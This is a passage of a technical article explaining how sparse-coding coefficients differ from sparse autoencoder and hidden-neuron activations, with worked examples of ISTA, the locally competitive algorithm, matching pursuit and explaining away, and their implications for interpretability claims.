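# Sparse-coding coefficients and feedforward sparse activations: how they differ, and what follows for claims about neurons and encoder features

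## Three quantities that are all called a sparse code

Sparse coding describes each item of data, such as a small patch of a photograph, as a weighted sum of a few elements from a larger set. It comes from computational neuroscience. Horace Barlow had hypothesized that sensory neurons represent the outside world accurately with as few of them active at any time as possible. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, applied a learning algorithm with that aim to natural images. The elements it learned resembled the receptive fields of simple cells in the primary visual cortex, which respond to localized, oriented patterns at a particular scale.

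Researchers now use "sparse code" for the output of a sparse-coding algorithm and for two other quantities. One is the output of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to break the internal state of a larger network into readable parts. The other is the activations of hidden neurons in ordinary networks, many of which are exactly zero for any one input. All three are lists of numbers, most of them zero, but they are computed differently, so a theorem about one need not hold for another.

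### The linear model

Sparse coding assumes that data arise from a simple linear model:

x = Da + ε

Here x is the input, a vector of m numbers; D is the dictionary, a matrix whose n columns are called atoms; a is the code, a vector of n weights; and ε is noise, usually Gaussian. Most methods fix the length of every atom at one. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) explain in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that without this constraint, a learning algorithm that penalizes large weights could shrink the weights and lengthen the atoms to compensate.

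A dictionary is overcomplete when it has more atoms than the input has dimensions (n > m). Its atoms then cannot all be orthogonal, so at least two of them overlap. The usual measure of this overlap is the coherence, μ, which is the largest absolute cosine similarity between two different atoms. In an overcomplete dictionary, many different codes also reconstruct the same input.

For example, suppose the atoms in two dimensions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and the diagonal (0.71, 0.71). The input (1, 1) is the sum of the first two atoms, so (1, 1, 0) is a valid code. The input is also 1.41 times the diagonal atom, so (0, 0, 1.41) is another. Any weighted average of these two codes also works, so there are infinitely many valid codes, and the linear equations alone don't determine which one to use.

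Sparsity gives a reason to prefer one code over another. The most direct measure of sparsity is the number of non-zero entries in the code, written ‖a‖₀. The positions of those entries are the code's support. The diagonal code is sparser by this measure, with one non-zero entry against two. But finding the code with the fewest non-zero entries is a hard combinatorial problem in general (NP-hard), so most methods replace the count with the L1 sum, ‖a‖₁, which adds up the absolute values of the entries. In the example, the diagonal code also has the smaller L1 sum, 1.41 against 2.

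Minimizing the L1 sum does not always give the same solutions as minimizing the count. *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* (2023) gives two reasons why the L1 sum is popular. It makes the problem convex, so a search cannot get stuck in a merely local minimum, and under certain conditions minimizing it gives the same solutions as minimizing the count. The study also tried penalties closer to the count than the L1 sum is, and one of them produced the sparsest codes when the dictionary was only slightly overcomplete.

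### Coefficients and activations

Given a set of inputs, sparse coding looks for the dictionary and the codes that together minimize

Σᵢ ( ‖xᵢ − Daᵢ‖² + λ‖aᵢ‖₁ )

The first term is the reconstruction error, and λ sets the strength of the penalty for using atoms. The standard procedure alternates between solving for each input's code with the dictionary fixed and improving the dictionary with the codes fixed. After learning, the dictionary no longer changes, but every new input still needs its own minimization to find its code. A coefficient is a weight found by this minimization.

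The search chooses the coefficients of all the atoms together, so each atom's coefficient depends on how much of the input the others already account for. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, Olshausen and Field (1997) pointed out that when atoms overlap, a sparse code uses only those needed to represent a given input. The coefficients are therefore not a purely linear function of the input, even though the model reconstructs the input linearly from them. They proposed this as a possible explanation for weak non-linearities in the responses of cortical simple cells.

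A sparse autoencoder has two parts:

encoder: z = σ(Wₑx + bₑ)

decoder: x̂ = W_d z + b_d

The function σ is a simple non-linearity, often a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The columns of W_d play the role of atoms. Training adjusts both sets of weights over a large body of inputs to lower much the same loss that sparse coding minimizes, a reconstruction error plus a penalty on activity. The weights are then fixed, and a new input passes through one matrix multiplication and one non-linearity to produce the activations. No step at this stage compares the code with the input or searches for a sparser one. Statisticians call this amortized inference, because one long training run replaces a separate optimization for every input. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) note in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* that the encoder may therefore return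 a suboptimal code. The shortfall is called the amortization gap.

In the two-dimensional example, the simplest encoder uses the three atoms as its weights, with no bias. For the input (1, 1), it returns (1, 1, 1.41). All three units fire because each atom partly resembles the input, and the decoder reconstructs (2, 2), twice the input. Sparse coding with a small λ gives the diagonal atom a coefficient just under 1.41 and the other two atoms coefficients of zero. A trained encoder has better weights and biases and need not make this mistake, but each of its ReLU units still depends on the input only through its own weighted sum.

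A smaller difference is that coefficients in classical sparse coding can be negative, while a ReLU encoder outputs only zero or positive values. Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that an axis such as "pressure too high" versus "pressure too low" therefore takes up two encoder units where one signed coefficient would do. This difference is easy to remove by forbidding negative coefficients or, as they do, by building an encoder with signed outputs.

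The hidden neurons of an ordinary network can have the same formula as the encoder, h = ReLU(Wx + b), but they are trained differently. The network's loss measures how well it performs a task, such as classifying images or predicting the next word, and it has no decoder to reconstruct x. A hidden neuron's outgoing weights feed the next layer, so the neuron has no atom in the strict sense. Its activation may often be zero, either because its pre-activation happens to be negative or because the designers added an L1 penalty on activations to the task loss.

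| | Sparse-coding coefficients | SAE encoder activations | Hidden-neuron activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is optimized | Reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty, by choice of the code and the dictionary | Reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty or limit, by choice of encoder and decoder weights | Task loss, sometimes plus a sparsity penalty, by choice of network weights |
| When | For each input, even after the dictionary is final | In training only | In training only |
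| Is there a decoder? | Yes, the dictionary | Yes, a linear layer that learns together with the encoder | No |
| Do units affect one another on a given input? | Yes, overlapping atoms compete to explain it | Not with ReLU; in a TopK encoder, which keeps only the k largest values, units compete by rank | Not within a plain ReLU layer |

The sparse autoencoder takes its objective from sparse coding and its arithmetic from the hidden layer, which helps explain why the same names are used for all three. The differences in the table affect what a zero means. In the example, the atom (1, 0) matches the input quite well, but its coefficient is zero because the diagonal atom makes it unnecessary. A zero from a ReLU unit means only that the unit's own weighted sum did not rise above its threshold. Concluding from a zero that a feature is absent therefore relies on different evidence in each case.

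### Superposition and the turn to dictionary methods

Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks compute their outputs, turned to sparse coding because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. They call such neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

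Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied a possible cause, called superposition, in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Suppose a network represents each feature of its input as a direction in a layer's activation space. If more features are useful than the layer has dimensions, the network can still store them all as overlapping directions, though they then interfere with one another to some extent. At most n directions in n dimensions can be exactly orthogonal, but the number that can be almost orthogonal, and so interfere little, grows exponentially with n.

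"Toy Models of Superposition" tested when a network will accept interference between features in order to represent more of them than it has dimensions. A toy model was trained to compress five features of varying importance into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were dense (usually present), the model gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. At 80 percent sparsity it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Rare features seldom occur together, so the interference seldom does harm. Sparsity here is the probability that a feature is zero across inputs. This differs from the number of non-zeros in one input's code, though the two are related when there are many features.

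Superposition fits the linear model closely. The layer's activation vector is x, the feature directions are the atoms, and the strengths of the features on that input are the code. Recovering the features then means finding an overcomplete dictionary and a sparse code for each vector. Elhage and colleagues called this "a relatively standard *sparse coding* problem", though an enormous one for a large language model. According to *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a report on features in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, their paper prompted the efforts to decode superposition with dictionary learning, the general name for methods that learn D from data.

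Most of those efforts did not use sparse coding in the sense defined above. Bricken and colleagues tried several classical dictionary-learning methods but settled on a sparse autoencoder, partly because it scales and partly because they worried that a stronger method might find features the model cannot use. They trained it on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features. This set-up includes two of the three quantities, the hidden neurons' activations, which are the data x, and the encoder's activations, which are the proposed code for x. Because the layer was a ReLU layer, both contain many zeros, and the claim that the encoder's activations are the "sparse code" of the neurons' activations depends on the encoder having found the right zeros.

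### How the names merge

Researchers borrowed the idea of sparsity from sparse coding before anyone trained autoencoders on language models. In *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011) gave sparsity as one of their main arguments for using the ReLU in deep networks. They traced the concept to Olshausen and Field's work on the visual system, noted that the sparsity penalties in earlier deep networks had left neurons with small but non-zero values, and wrote that a rectifier yields "real zeros of activations and thus truly sparse representations". This is correct if sparsity is measured by counting zeros. But they also reported that about half of the hidden outputs are exactly zero right after random initialization, and those zeros cannot reflect a choice among competing explanations of the input. Zeros alone are enough for some of the benefits the paper lists,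 such as less computation, but not for disentangling the factors behind the data, which Glorot, Bordes and Bengio also hoped sparse representations would do.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) merges sparse coding and sparse autoencoders more closely. They identify their task with sparse dictionary learning, citing Olshausen and Field, and then train a one-layer ReLU autoencoder whose encoder and decoder share weights. They write that the hidden layer consists of "the coefficients we use in our reconstruction", and their public code repository is named "sparse_coding". They support the method by citing empirical and theoretical work showing that reconstruction with an L1 penalty can recover the features that generated the data. But sparse coding and the autoencoder can compute different codes even though both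 use this penalty, so a recovery result for codes that an optimizer finds does not carry over to a ReLU layer without further argument. Informal explanations of this line of work go further and count an autoencoder with an L1 penalty as a common method of sparse coding.

A sparse coding method can also be called an autoencoder. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) present a method that has no encoder and updates the code of each input step by step. They call it an "encoder-free sparse coding model" in the abstract and an "encoder-free iterative SAE" a page later. By the definitions above, its outputs are coefficients, or more exactly the inferred probabilities that each atom is present. A reader who saw only the second name could mistake its results for those of autoencoders with a single-pass encoder, which are the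 baselines it is compared against.

Many of the same authors draw the distinction themselves, so this is not a general confusion. O'Neill and colleagues cite Olshausen and Field for networks in which few neurons are active, but in the same paragraph they distinguish autoencoders, which learn an encoding function, from sparse coding, which solves an optimization problem for each input. Vafaii and colleagues compare amortized and iterative inference before introducing their own method. Bricken and colleagues call the problem of finding sparse features "mathematically identical" to dictionary learning, but they call the autoencoder a "weak dictionary learning algorithm". *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) compares several ways of computing the code. It treats the standard encoder as an approximation to sparse inference and adds that wrong codes give wrong feature attributions no matter how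 good the reconstruction is.

Elhage and colleagues compared their toy model with compressed sensing, the mathematical theory of recovering a sparse vector from fewer measurements than it has entries. They noted that compressed sensing solves an optimization problem, whereas their model has only a single network layer, so its algorithms are "in principle, much more powerful than our toy model". They also listed an L1 penalty on a network's own hidden activations and sparse coding of a trained network's activations as separate strategies against superposition.

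People who work on these methods therefore know the distinction well, and it is lost mainly when researchers take a citation or a theorem from one literature and use it in another. Decades of theory and experiments on sparse coding are mostly about coefficients. Which of those results also hold for SAE encoder activations, and which for hidden neuron activations?

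## How sparse coding infers its coefficients

The answer depends on what the search for coefficients does beyond comparing the input with each atom in turn. For one input and a fixed dictionary, the search minimizes

E(a) = ½‖x − Da‖² + λ‖a‖₁

This is one term of the sum in the previous section, with a factor of one half that simplifies the derivatives and only rescales λ. Statisticians call the problem the lasso. When atoms overlap, there is generally no formula for the solution, so algorithms start from some code and improve it step by step.

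### Iterative soft thresholding

The standard algorithm is iterative soft thresholding (ISTA). It handles the two terms of the objective separately because the squared error is smooth, while the L1 sum has a corner wherever a coefficient is zero.

The gradient of the squared error is −Dᵀ(x − Da). The vector x − Da is the residual, the part of the input that the current code leaves unexplained, and multiplying by Dᵀ takes the dot product of every atom with it. A downhill step of size η therefore leads to

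v = a + ηDᵀ(x − Da)

Each coefficient has moved in proportion to how well its atom matches the residual.

The penalty comes next. If η is at most one divided by the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD, a simple bowl-shaped function touches the squared error at the current code and lies above it everywhere else. The bottom of the bowl is at v, and the bowl curves equally in all directions. Adding the L1 penalty to the bowl therefore leaves a separate small problem for each coefficient:

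minimize (1/2η)(aᵢ − vᵢ)² + λ|aᵢ|

For positive aᵢ the derivative is (aᵢ − vᵢ)/η + λ, which is zero at aᵢ = vᵢ − ηλ. If vᵢ is positive but smaller than ηλ, this point is negative and the minimum is at zero. Negative values of vᵢ behave as a mirror image. So the solution moves every entry of v toward zero by ηλ, and any entry that is already within ηλ of zero becomes exactly zero. This operation is soft thresholding, written S below, and the full update is

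aₜ₊₁ = S(aₜ + ηDᵀ(x − Daₜ))

No step can raise E, because the bowl lies above the squared error and touches it where the step starts. E is also convex, so the codes converge to its minimum. Implementations typically start from an all-zero code for each input, as *Stop Probing, Start Coding* describes. FISTA, a faster variant used in many recent experiments, adds momentum to the same step.

Multiplying out the bracket separates two influences on each coefficient:

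aₜ₊₁ = S(aₜ + η[Dᵀx − DᵀDaₜ])

The first term, Dᵀx, is the feedforward drive, the dot product of each atom with the input. It stays the same throughout the search. The second depends on the current code through DᵀD, the matrix of dot products between atoms. Its diagonal entries, which are all one when the atoms have unit length, limit each coefficient's growth in proportion to its size. The off-diagonal entries are the overlaps between different atoms. If atoms i and j have a dot product of 0.6, a coefficient of 1 on atom j lowers the net drive to atom i by 0.6. Two such atoms suppress each other when both are active, but an atom with a zero coefficient has no effect on the others. If the dot product is negative, a positive coefficient on one atom raises the drive to the other.

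Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, draw the algorithm as a loop with these two parts, a filter matrix that receives the input and an interaction matrix that receives the current code. The loop is needed because the atoms of an overcomplete dictionary cannot all be orthogonal. If they were, the interaction matrix's off-diagonal entries would be zero, and soft-thresholding the feedforward drive by λ would solve the problem in one step.

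### An example with four atoms

Consider four atoms in three dimensions:

d1 = (1, 0, 0), d2 = (0, 1, 0), d3 = (0, 0, 1), d4 = (0.6, 0, 0.8)

The first three dictionary vectors, d1, d2 and d3, are orthogonal. The fourth, d4, has a dot product of 0.6 with d1 and 0.8 with d3. The input is d1 + 0.3·d2, or (1, 0.3, 0), so it was made without d4. λ is 0.1, and the coefficients must be non-negative. The largest eigenvalue of DᵀD is 2, so the step size can be 0.5.

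The feedforward drive is (1, 0.3, 0, 0.6). The drive to d4 is twice the drive to d2, although the input contains d2 but not d4. Starting from zero coefficients, the first step halves these numbers and subtracts ηλ = 0.05 from the nonzero ones, which gives (0.45, 0.10, 0, 0.25).

This code reconstructs (0.60, 0.10, 0.20), and the residual is (0.40, 0.20, −0.20). The last entry is negative because d4 has contributed 0.20 to the third dimension, where the input is zero. The match between d4 and the residual is now 0.6 × 0.40 − 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.08. At each step, a non-zero coefficient changes by η times the difference between its atom's match and λ, so it grows while the match is above 0.1 and shrinks while the match is below 0.1. The match for d4 was 0.6 at the start and stays below 0.1 from then on.

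| Step | Coefficient of d1 | Coefficient of d2 | Coefficient of d4 | Match of d4 with the residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.678 | 0.175 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.07 |
| Limit | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.06 |

The coefficient of d3 is zero throughout. The coefficient of d4 rises in the first step because nothing yet accounts for the part of the input that d4 shares with d1. As the coefficient of d1 grows, d1 accounts for that part, and the coefficient of d4 reaches exactly zero at the tenth step. At convergence, the net drive to d4 is 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.06, which is too small to overcome the penalty.

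The feedforward drive to d4 includes no penalty for the third dimension, because the input is zero there and that dimension adds nothing to the dot product. The mismatch appears only after d4 has a positive coefficient and the search compares the reconstruction with the input.

The limit has the right support, but the L1 penalty has reduced the coefficients by 0.1 each from the generating weights of 1 and 0.3. For d2, that is a third of its weight. A smaller λ reduces this bias but also weakens the pressure toward zeros.

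### The same competition in continuous time

In 2008 Rozell and colleagues published the locally competitive algorithm, which solves the same kind of problem with a network of simple units, one per atom. Each unit has an internal state uᵢ, comparable to the voltage of a neuron, and an output aᵢ that is zero until the state passes a threshold. With soft thresholding, the equations are

τ du/dt = Dᵀx − u − (DᵀD − I)a

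a = S(u), with threshold λ

The input drives each state upward, and a leak pulls it back toward zero. The last term is inhibition from the other units, with a strength equal to the overlap between their atoms. Subtracting the identity matrix I removes the diagonal, so no unit inhibits itself. A unit below its threshold has zero output and does not inhibit the others.

When the states stop changing, the outputs satisfy the conditions for a minimum of the lasso objective. In the four-atom example, the states settle at (1, 0.3, 0, 0.06). Subtracting the threshold of 0.1 and replacing negative results with zero gives (0.9, 0.2, 0, 0), the same code as before. The state of d4 initially rises at 0.6 per unit of τ, twice as fast as d2's, and crosses the threshold before the output of d1 is large enough to bring it back down.

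Olshausen and Field (1996) had used a similar equation twelve years earlier, in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*. In their equation, each coefficient is influenced by a feedforward input term, a recurrent term built from the overlaps, and a non-linear self-inhibition term that comes from the sparsity penalty. Their equation governs the coefficient itself, whereas Rozell and colleagues separate the internal state from the output, so an inactive unit can output exactly zero while its state continues to change.

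### Matching pursuit

Matching pursuit drops the L1 penalty and builds the code one atom at a time. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) describes the algorithm and uses it as the encoder of a sparse autoencoder. The residual starts as the whole input. At each step, the algorithm takes the dot product of every atom with the residual and selects the atom with the largest dot product. It adds that value to the atom's coefficient and subtracts the atom, scaled by the same value, from the residual. It repeats this until it reaches a set number of steps or the residual is small enough.

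In the example, the first dot products are (1, 0.3, 0, 0.6), so the algorithm selects d1 with a coefficient of 1. The residual is then (0, 0.3, 0), which has a dot product of 0.3 with d2 and zero with the other atoms, including d4. After two steps the code is (1, 0.3, 0, 0), which reconstructs the input exactly, without shrinkage. The coefficient of d4 never rises above zero because the algorithm subtracts d1 before any other atom can enter.

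Each subtraction leaves a residual orthogonal to the atom just selected, so the reconstruction error never grows. But after a later subtraction, the residual may no longer be orthogonal to earlier atoms. A stricter version, orthogonal matching pursuit, prevents this by recomputing the coefficients of all the selected atoms after each selection. Costa and colleagues use the plain version and find that its residuals are often nearly orthogonal to all the earlier atoms anyway.

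The greedy choice can be a poor one. Take the same four atoms and the input d1 + d3, or (1, 0, 1). The dot product with d4 is 1.4, against 1 for each of the atoms that generated the input, so matching pursuit selects d4 first. If negative coefficients are allowed, it then needs 0.16 of d1 and −0.12 of d3 to correct the error, and the final code has three non-zero entries. The lasso with a very small λ gives about 0.25·d1 + 1.25·d4, which uses only two atoms but still isn't the generating code. The lasso selects this code because its L1 sum is 1.5, while the generating code has a sum of 2. Competition among atoms finds a code that reconstructs the input with a low penalty, but this is the generating code only under further conditions on the dictionary and the code, which a later section covers.

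### Explaining away

The way d1 removes the support for d4 is called explaining away in probability theory, where the probability of one cause falls when another cause accounts for the same evidence. Vafaii and colleagues illustrate this with rain and a sprinkler, either of which can make a lawn wet. Only the rain also wets the roof, so if the roof is wet too, the sprinkler becomes a less likely cause of the wet lawn.

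Suppose that rain and the sprinkler are independent, that each has a probability of 0.2, and that the lawn is wet only when at least one of them occurs, and always then. The probability of a wet lawn is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36. Given only that the lawn is wet, the probability that the sprinkler ran is 0.2/0.36, or about 0.56. If the roof is also wet, it must have rained, and the sprinkler's probability falls back to 0.2. If the roof is dry, only the sprinkler can have wet the lawn, so its probability is 1. The lawn is equally wet in all these cases, and the sprinkler doesn't affect the roof. The roof changes the sprinkler's probability only because it indicates whether rain already explains the wet lawn.

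The linear model behaves similarly. Suppose the input's first dimension is the wetness of the lawn and its second is the wetness of the roof. The sprinkler's atom is (1, 0) and the rain's is (0.71, 0.71), both from the previous section's two-dimensional example. With λ = 0.1, the input (1, 0), a wet lawn and a dry roof, gives the sprinkler a coefficient of 0.9 and the rain zero. The input (1, 1), where both are wet, gives the rain a coefficient of 1.31 and the sprinkler zero. The feedforward drive to the sprinkler is 1 in both cases, so its coefficient cannot be a function of that drive alone.

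Vafaii and colleagues tested how much these interactions matter by removing them from their iterative method. They used synthetic data with known atoms and measured how closely the learned dictionary matched the true one. Without the interactions, the match worsened as the atoms overlapped more. Restoring only the suppressive interactions improved the match substantially. With only the excitatory interactions, nearly the entire dictionary became active and the match was not comparable. The experiment scored the dictionary rather than the codes, so it shows that suppression during inference also affects what the method learns.

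### The most probable code under a sparse prior

The lasso objective itself has a probabilistic reading. Suppose that the noise is Gaussian with variance σ² and that, before any data arrive, each coefficient independently follows a Laplacian distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and decays as exp(−θ|aᵢ|). By Bayes' rule, the probability of a code given the input is then proportional to

exp(−‖x − Da‖² / 2σ²) · exp(−θ‖a‖₁)

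Taking the negative logarithm and multiplying by σ² gives the lasso objective with λ = σ²θ. *Probabilistic framework for the adaptation and comparison of image codes* (Lewicki and Olshausen, 1999) derives L1 coding this way. The lasso solution is thus the most probable code under a sparse prior, and λ is larger when the data are noisier or the prior has a narrower peak.

This reading also shows where explaining away comes from. The prior treats the coefficients as independent, but expanding the squared error produces a term for every pair of atoms: the product aᵢaⱼ multiplied by the atoms' overlap. These terms make the coefficients of overlapping atoms dependent once the input is observed, in the same way that rain and the sprinkler become dependent once the observer has seen the wet lawn.

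Lewicki and Olshausen point out that with a Gaussian prior in place of the Laplacian, the most probable code is linear in the input. Overlapping atoms still affect one another, but a single fixed matrix can account for all their interactions. With the Laplacian prior, a linear formula holds only for inputs whose codes have the same support (the set of active atoms) and the same signs. Much of the search is for the support, and the number of possible supports grows very quickly with the size of the dictionary.

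The lasso finds the most probable code, which is different from the probability that each atom is present. A Laplacian prior is continuous, so it gives a coefficient of exactly zero no probability at all. The lasso solution contains zeros because the distribution peaks where some coefficients are zero, but codes drawn at random from the full distribution would have almost none. A zero from the lasso means only that, given the other coefficients, adding a little of that atom would reduce the error by less than it would increase the penalty. Vafaii and colleagues' method, which infers the probability that each atom is present, is closer to the rain and sprinkler example.

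### What Olshausen and Field did

Learning a dictionary adds an outer loop around this search. In their 1996 experiment, Olshausen and Field trained 192 basis functions, their name for atoms, on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest. They had filtered the photographs to balance the spatial frequencies. For each patch, they minimized the cost over the coefficients, stopping when the cost changed by less than 1 percent. They updated the basis functions after every 100 patches and reached a stable solution after about 4,000 updates, so inference ran about 400,000 times during learning.

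Each update changed a basis function in proportion to the residual multiplied by that function's coefficient, averaged over patches. If a function's coefficient was near zero on a patch, that patch barely changed the function, even if the two looked alike. The learned dictionary therefore depended on how competition between the functions had set their coefficients in every previous round.

In their main experiment, Olshausen and Field used the penalty log(1 + a²), with each coefficient scaled by a constant, rather than the L1 sum. They reported qualitatively similar results with the absolute value. The slope of the logarithmic penalty is zero at the origin, so it makes coefficients small without making them exactly zero. The original "sparse code" was thus a set of values with a strong peak near zero. They measured this peak by kurtosis, which is high for distributions with many values near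 zero and a few large ones. Kurtosis was 20 after learning, but it was already 7.0 with random basis functions, and they attributed this positive kurtosis to the sparsifying inference. Some of the sparsity in a sparse code therefore comes from the inference and would appear with an arbitrary dictionary.

In 1996, Olshausen and Field interpreted the sparsity cost as the negative logarithm of a prior on the coefficients. Olshausen's *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes* placed the learning algorithm within a maximum-likelihood framework, which aims to find the dictionary that makes the observed images most probable. Lewicki and Olshausen later noted that the 1996 algorithm used only the most probable code for each image and ignored the spread of other plausible codes. It therefore needed a separate step to rescale the atoms. They instead used a Gaussian approximation around the most probable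 code, and learned dictionaries with up to twice as many atoms as pixels. Most of the atoms were again localized and oriented.

The localized, oriented filters this work is known for are the dictionary's basis functions. They are also the weights of the feedforward drive, but a coefficient's response to an image depends on the recurrent and sparsity terms as well, so Olshausen and Field wrote that the functions were "not strictly equivalent" to receptive fields. They mapped the receptive fields separately, as a physiologist would, by presenting small spots at every position and recording the coefficient each time. The resulting maps had the same general form as the basis functions but covered somewhat smaller areas. In the 1997 paper they turned to overcomplete dictionaries, where the difference between a linear filter and an inferred coefficient matters more.

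The resemblance between these filters and simple cells is evidence about a dictionary learned under a sparsity objective, but it is little evidence about how a cell computes its response. Olshausen and Field noted that Bell and Sejnowski had obtained similar results with a related model, independent component analysis. Lewicki and Olshausen explain that this model has no separate noise term and allows no more basis functions than input dimensions. With as many basis functions as dimensions, each image has only one exact code, and a single matrix multiplication computes it. Similar oriented filters can therefore come from a model that needs no iterative inference.

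## How a hidden unit or encoder computes its activation in one pass

A hidden layer and a standard SAE encoder both compute their output as

z = σ(Wx + b)

A single unit computes zᵢ = σ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ), where wᵢ is the i-th row of W. When σ acts on each unit separately, as a ReLU does, the unit's activation depends on the input x only through the dot product wᵢ·x.

### Flat and bent response surfaces

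Changing the input in a direction orthogonal to wᵢ does not change the projection, so the activation stays the same. The inputs that give a ReLU unit a particular positive activation form a hyperplane perpendicular to wᵢ.

Very different inputs can produce the same activation. Take the four atoms from the previous section, d1 = (1, 0, 0), d2 = (0, 1, 0), d3 = (0, 0, 1) and d4 = (0.6, 0, 0.8), and a unit whose weights are d4. The inputs (1, 0.3, 0), which is d1 + 0.3·d2, and (0.36, 0, 0.48), which is 0.6·d4, both have a dot product of 0.6 with d4, so the unit must respond equally to them. Sparse coding with λ = 0.1 gives d4 a coefficient of zero for the first input and 0.5 for the second.

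For a sparse-coding coefficient, the surface of inputs that give it a fixed value bends. In the plane of the first and third dimensions, again with λ = 0.1, the inputs that give d4 a coefficient of 0.5 lie on a line perpendicular to d4 when they are close to d4's direction, as they would for a single-pass unit. But once the first dimension exceeds 0.4, d1 becomes active, and d4's coefficient then depends only on the third dimension. When the first dimension is 1, the third must be 0.45 for d4's coefficient to be 0.5, whereas a single-pass unit with a threshold of 0.1 reaches 0.5 with the third dimension at zero.

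Paiton, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks*, measured such surfaces in networks that run the locally competitive algorithm (LCA), the continuous-time form of sparse coding. They trained the networks on natural images, picked 100 units at random and recorded each unit's response to 900 inputs in each of 600 planes through its weight vector. The surfaces curved away from the origin in nearly all the planes relevant to the data, and curved more when the dictionary was more overcomplete. A unit with such a surface responds less as the input moves away from its weight vector, even when the input's projection onto that vector stays the same.

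LCA units were also more sharply tuned to the orientation of gratings than units in a linear autoencoder or in a sparse autoencoder with a sigmoid non-linearity, although all three networks had learned oriented filters. Another test compared LCA units with linear units that had the same feedforward weights. Of 100,000 image patches, fewer drove the LCA units to at least half their maximum. But the linear units had no threshold, and a threshold alone would also reduce the count, so this test does not isolate the effect of competition. The curvature is better evidence, because adding a threshold to a single-pass unit cannot bend its surface.

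A hidden unit deep in a network has a flat surface in the space of its own layer's inputs but can have a curved one in the space of the network's inputs. Paiton and colleagues note that several layers together can produce curved surfaces and could in theory reproduce LCA's computation, but the usual training losses do not measure whether they do.

### The first step of sparse coding is a ReLU layer

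The search for coefficients and the single-pass layer share a formula, which is a large part of why people confuse them. Iterative soft thresholding (ISTA) updates the code by

aₜ₊₁ = S(aₜ + η[Dᵀx − DᵀDaₜ])

If the search starts from a₀ = 0, both terms that contain the code vanish in the first step, which leaves S(ηDᵀx). With non-negative coefficients, soft thresholding subtracts ηλ and replaces negative results with zero, so

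a₁ = ReLU(ηDᵀx − ηλ)

This is exactly a ReLU layer with weights W = ηDᵀ and a bias of −ηλ for every unit. Its weights are "tied" to the decoder's, meaning they are the same numbers apart from the factor η. If coefficients can have either sign, the equivalent layer has two ReLU units per atom. *Algorithm Unrolling* (2019), a review, describes every ISTA step as a linear operation followed by a threshold function that resembles a ReLU. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, presents the sparse autoencoder as a one-layer network trained with the lasso loss.

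Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, derive the main types of SAE encoder from this first step. They set η to one and vary the penalty. The step then chooses the code that minimizes half its squared distance from Dᵀx plus the penalty:

- An L1 penalty on non-negative codes gives a ReLU with a threshold of λ.
- A penalty of λ for each non-zero entry gives a function called JumpReLU, which either keeps a value u unchanged or sets it to zero. Keeping u costs λ and removing it costs u²/2, so the function keeps values above √(2λ).
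- A limit of k non-zero entries gives TopK, which keeps the k largest values.

One step only approximates the sparse-coding solution, so Zhu and colleagues then replace the tied weights and bias with free parameters learned in training.

The identity is exact for the first step, which is the only one in which atoms do not compete, because the code starts at zero and DᵀDaₜ is therefore zero. In the four-atom example with η = 0.5, the first step gives d1 a coefficient of 0.45, so the second step subtracts 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27 from the drive to d4. From the second step on, each coefficient depends on several projections of the input, and the active atoms determine which ones.

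The step size of one is also too large for ISTA's guarantee whenever the dictionary is overcomplete and its atoms have unit length. The step can overshoot, as in the first section's two-dimensional example, where tied weights without a bias reconstructed (1, 1) as (2, 2), an error as large as an all-zero code would give. Training can correct such errors of scale if the encoder's weights are not tied to the decoder's. But the encoder is then no longer an ISTA step for its own decoder, and the derivation does not bound how far its code is from the lasso solution.

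### The four-atom example in one pass

With tied weights and η = 1, the pre-activations for the input (1, 0.3, 0) are (1, 0.3, 0, 0.6). A threshold of 0.1, which is the same as a bias of −0.1, gives

(0.9, 0.2, 0, 0.5)

The first three entries match the lasso solution, but the fourth should be zero. The decoder turns this code into (1.2, 0.2, 0.4), although the input's third entry is zero.

A threshold of 0.6 switches d4 off, but the code becomes (0.4, 0, 0, 0), which also loses d2 and more than halves d1. No shared threshold gives the right support, because d4 stays off only at 0.6 or above and d2 stays on only below 0.3. Keeping the two largest pre-activations selects d1 and d4. Giving d4 its own threshold of 0.6 would fix this input, but the input 2·d1 would still switch d4 on, with a pre-activation of 1.2.

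Training can also change the weights. Suppose a unit should respond to d4 but not to d1 or d3. Since d4 = 0.6·d1 + 0.8·d3, any weights w satisfy

w·d4 = 0.6(w·d1) + 0.8(w·d3)

For any linear readout w, if w·d1 and w·d3 are both zero or negative, then so is w·d4.

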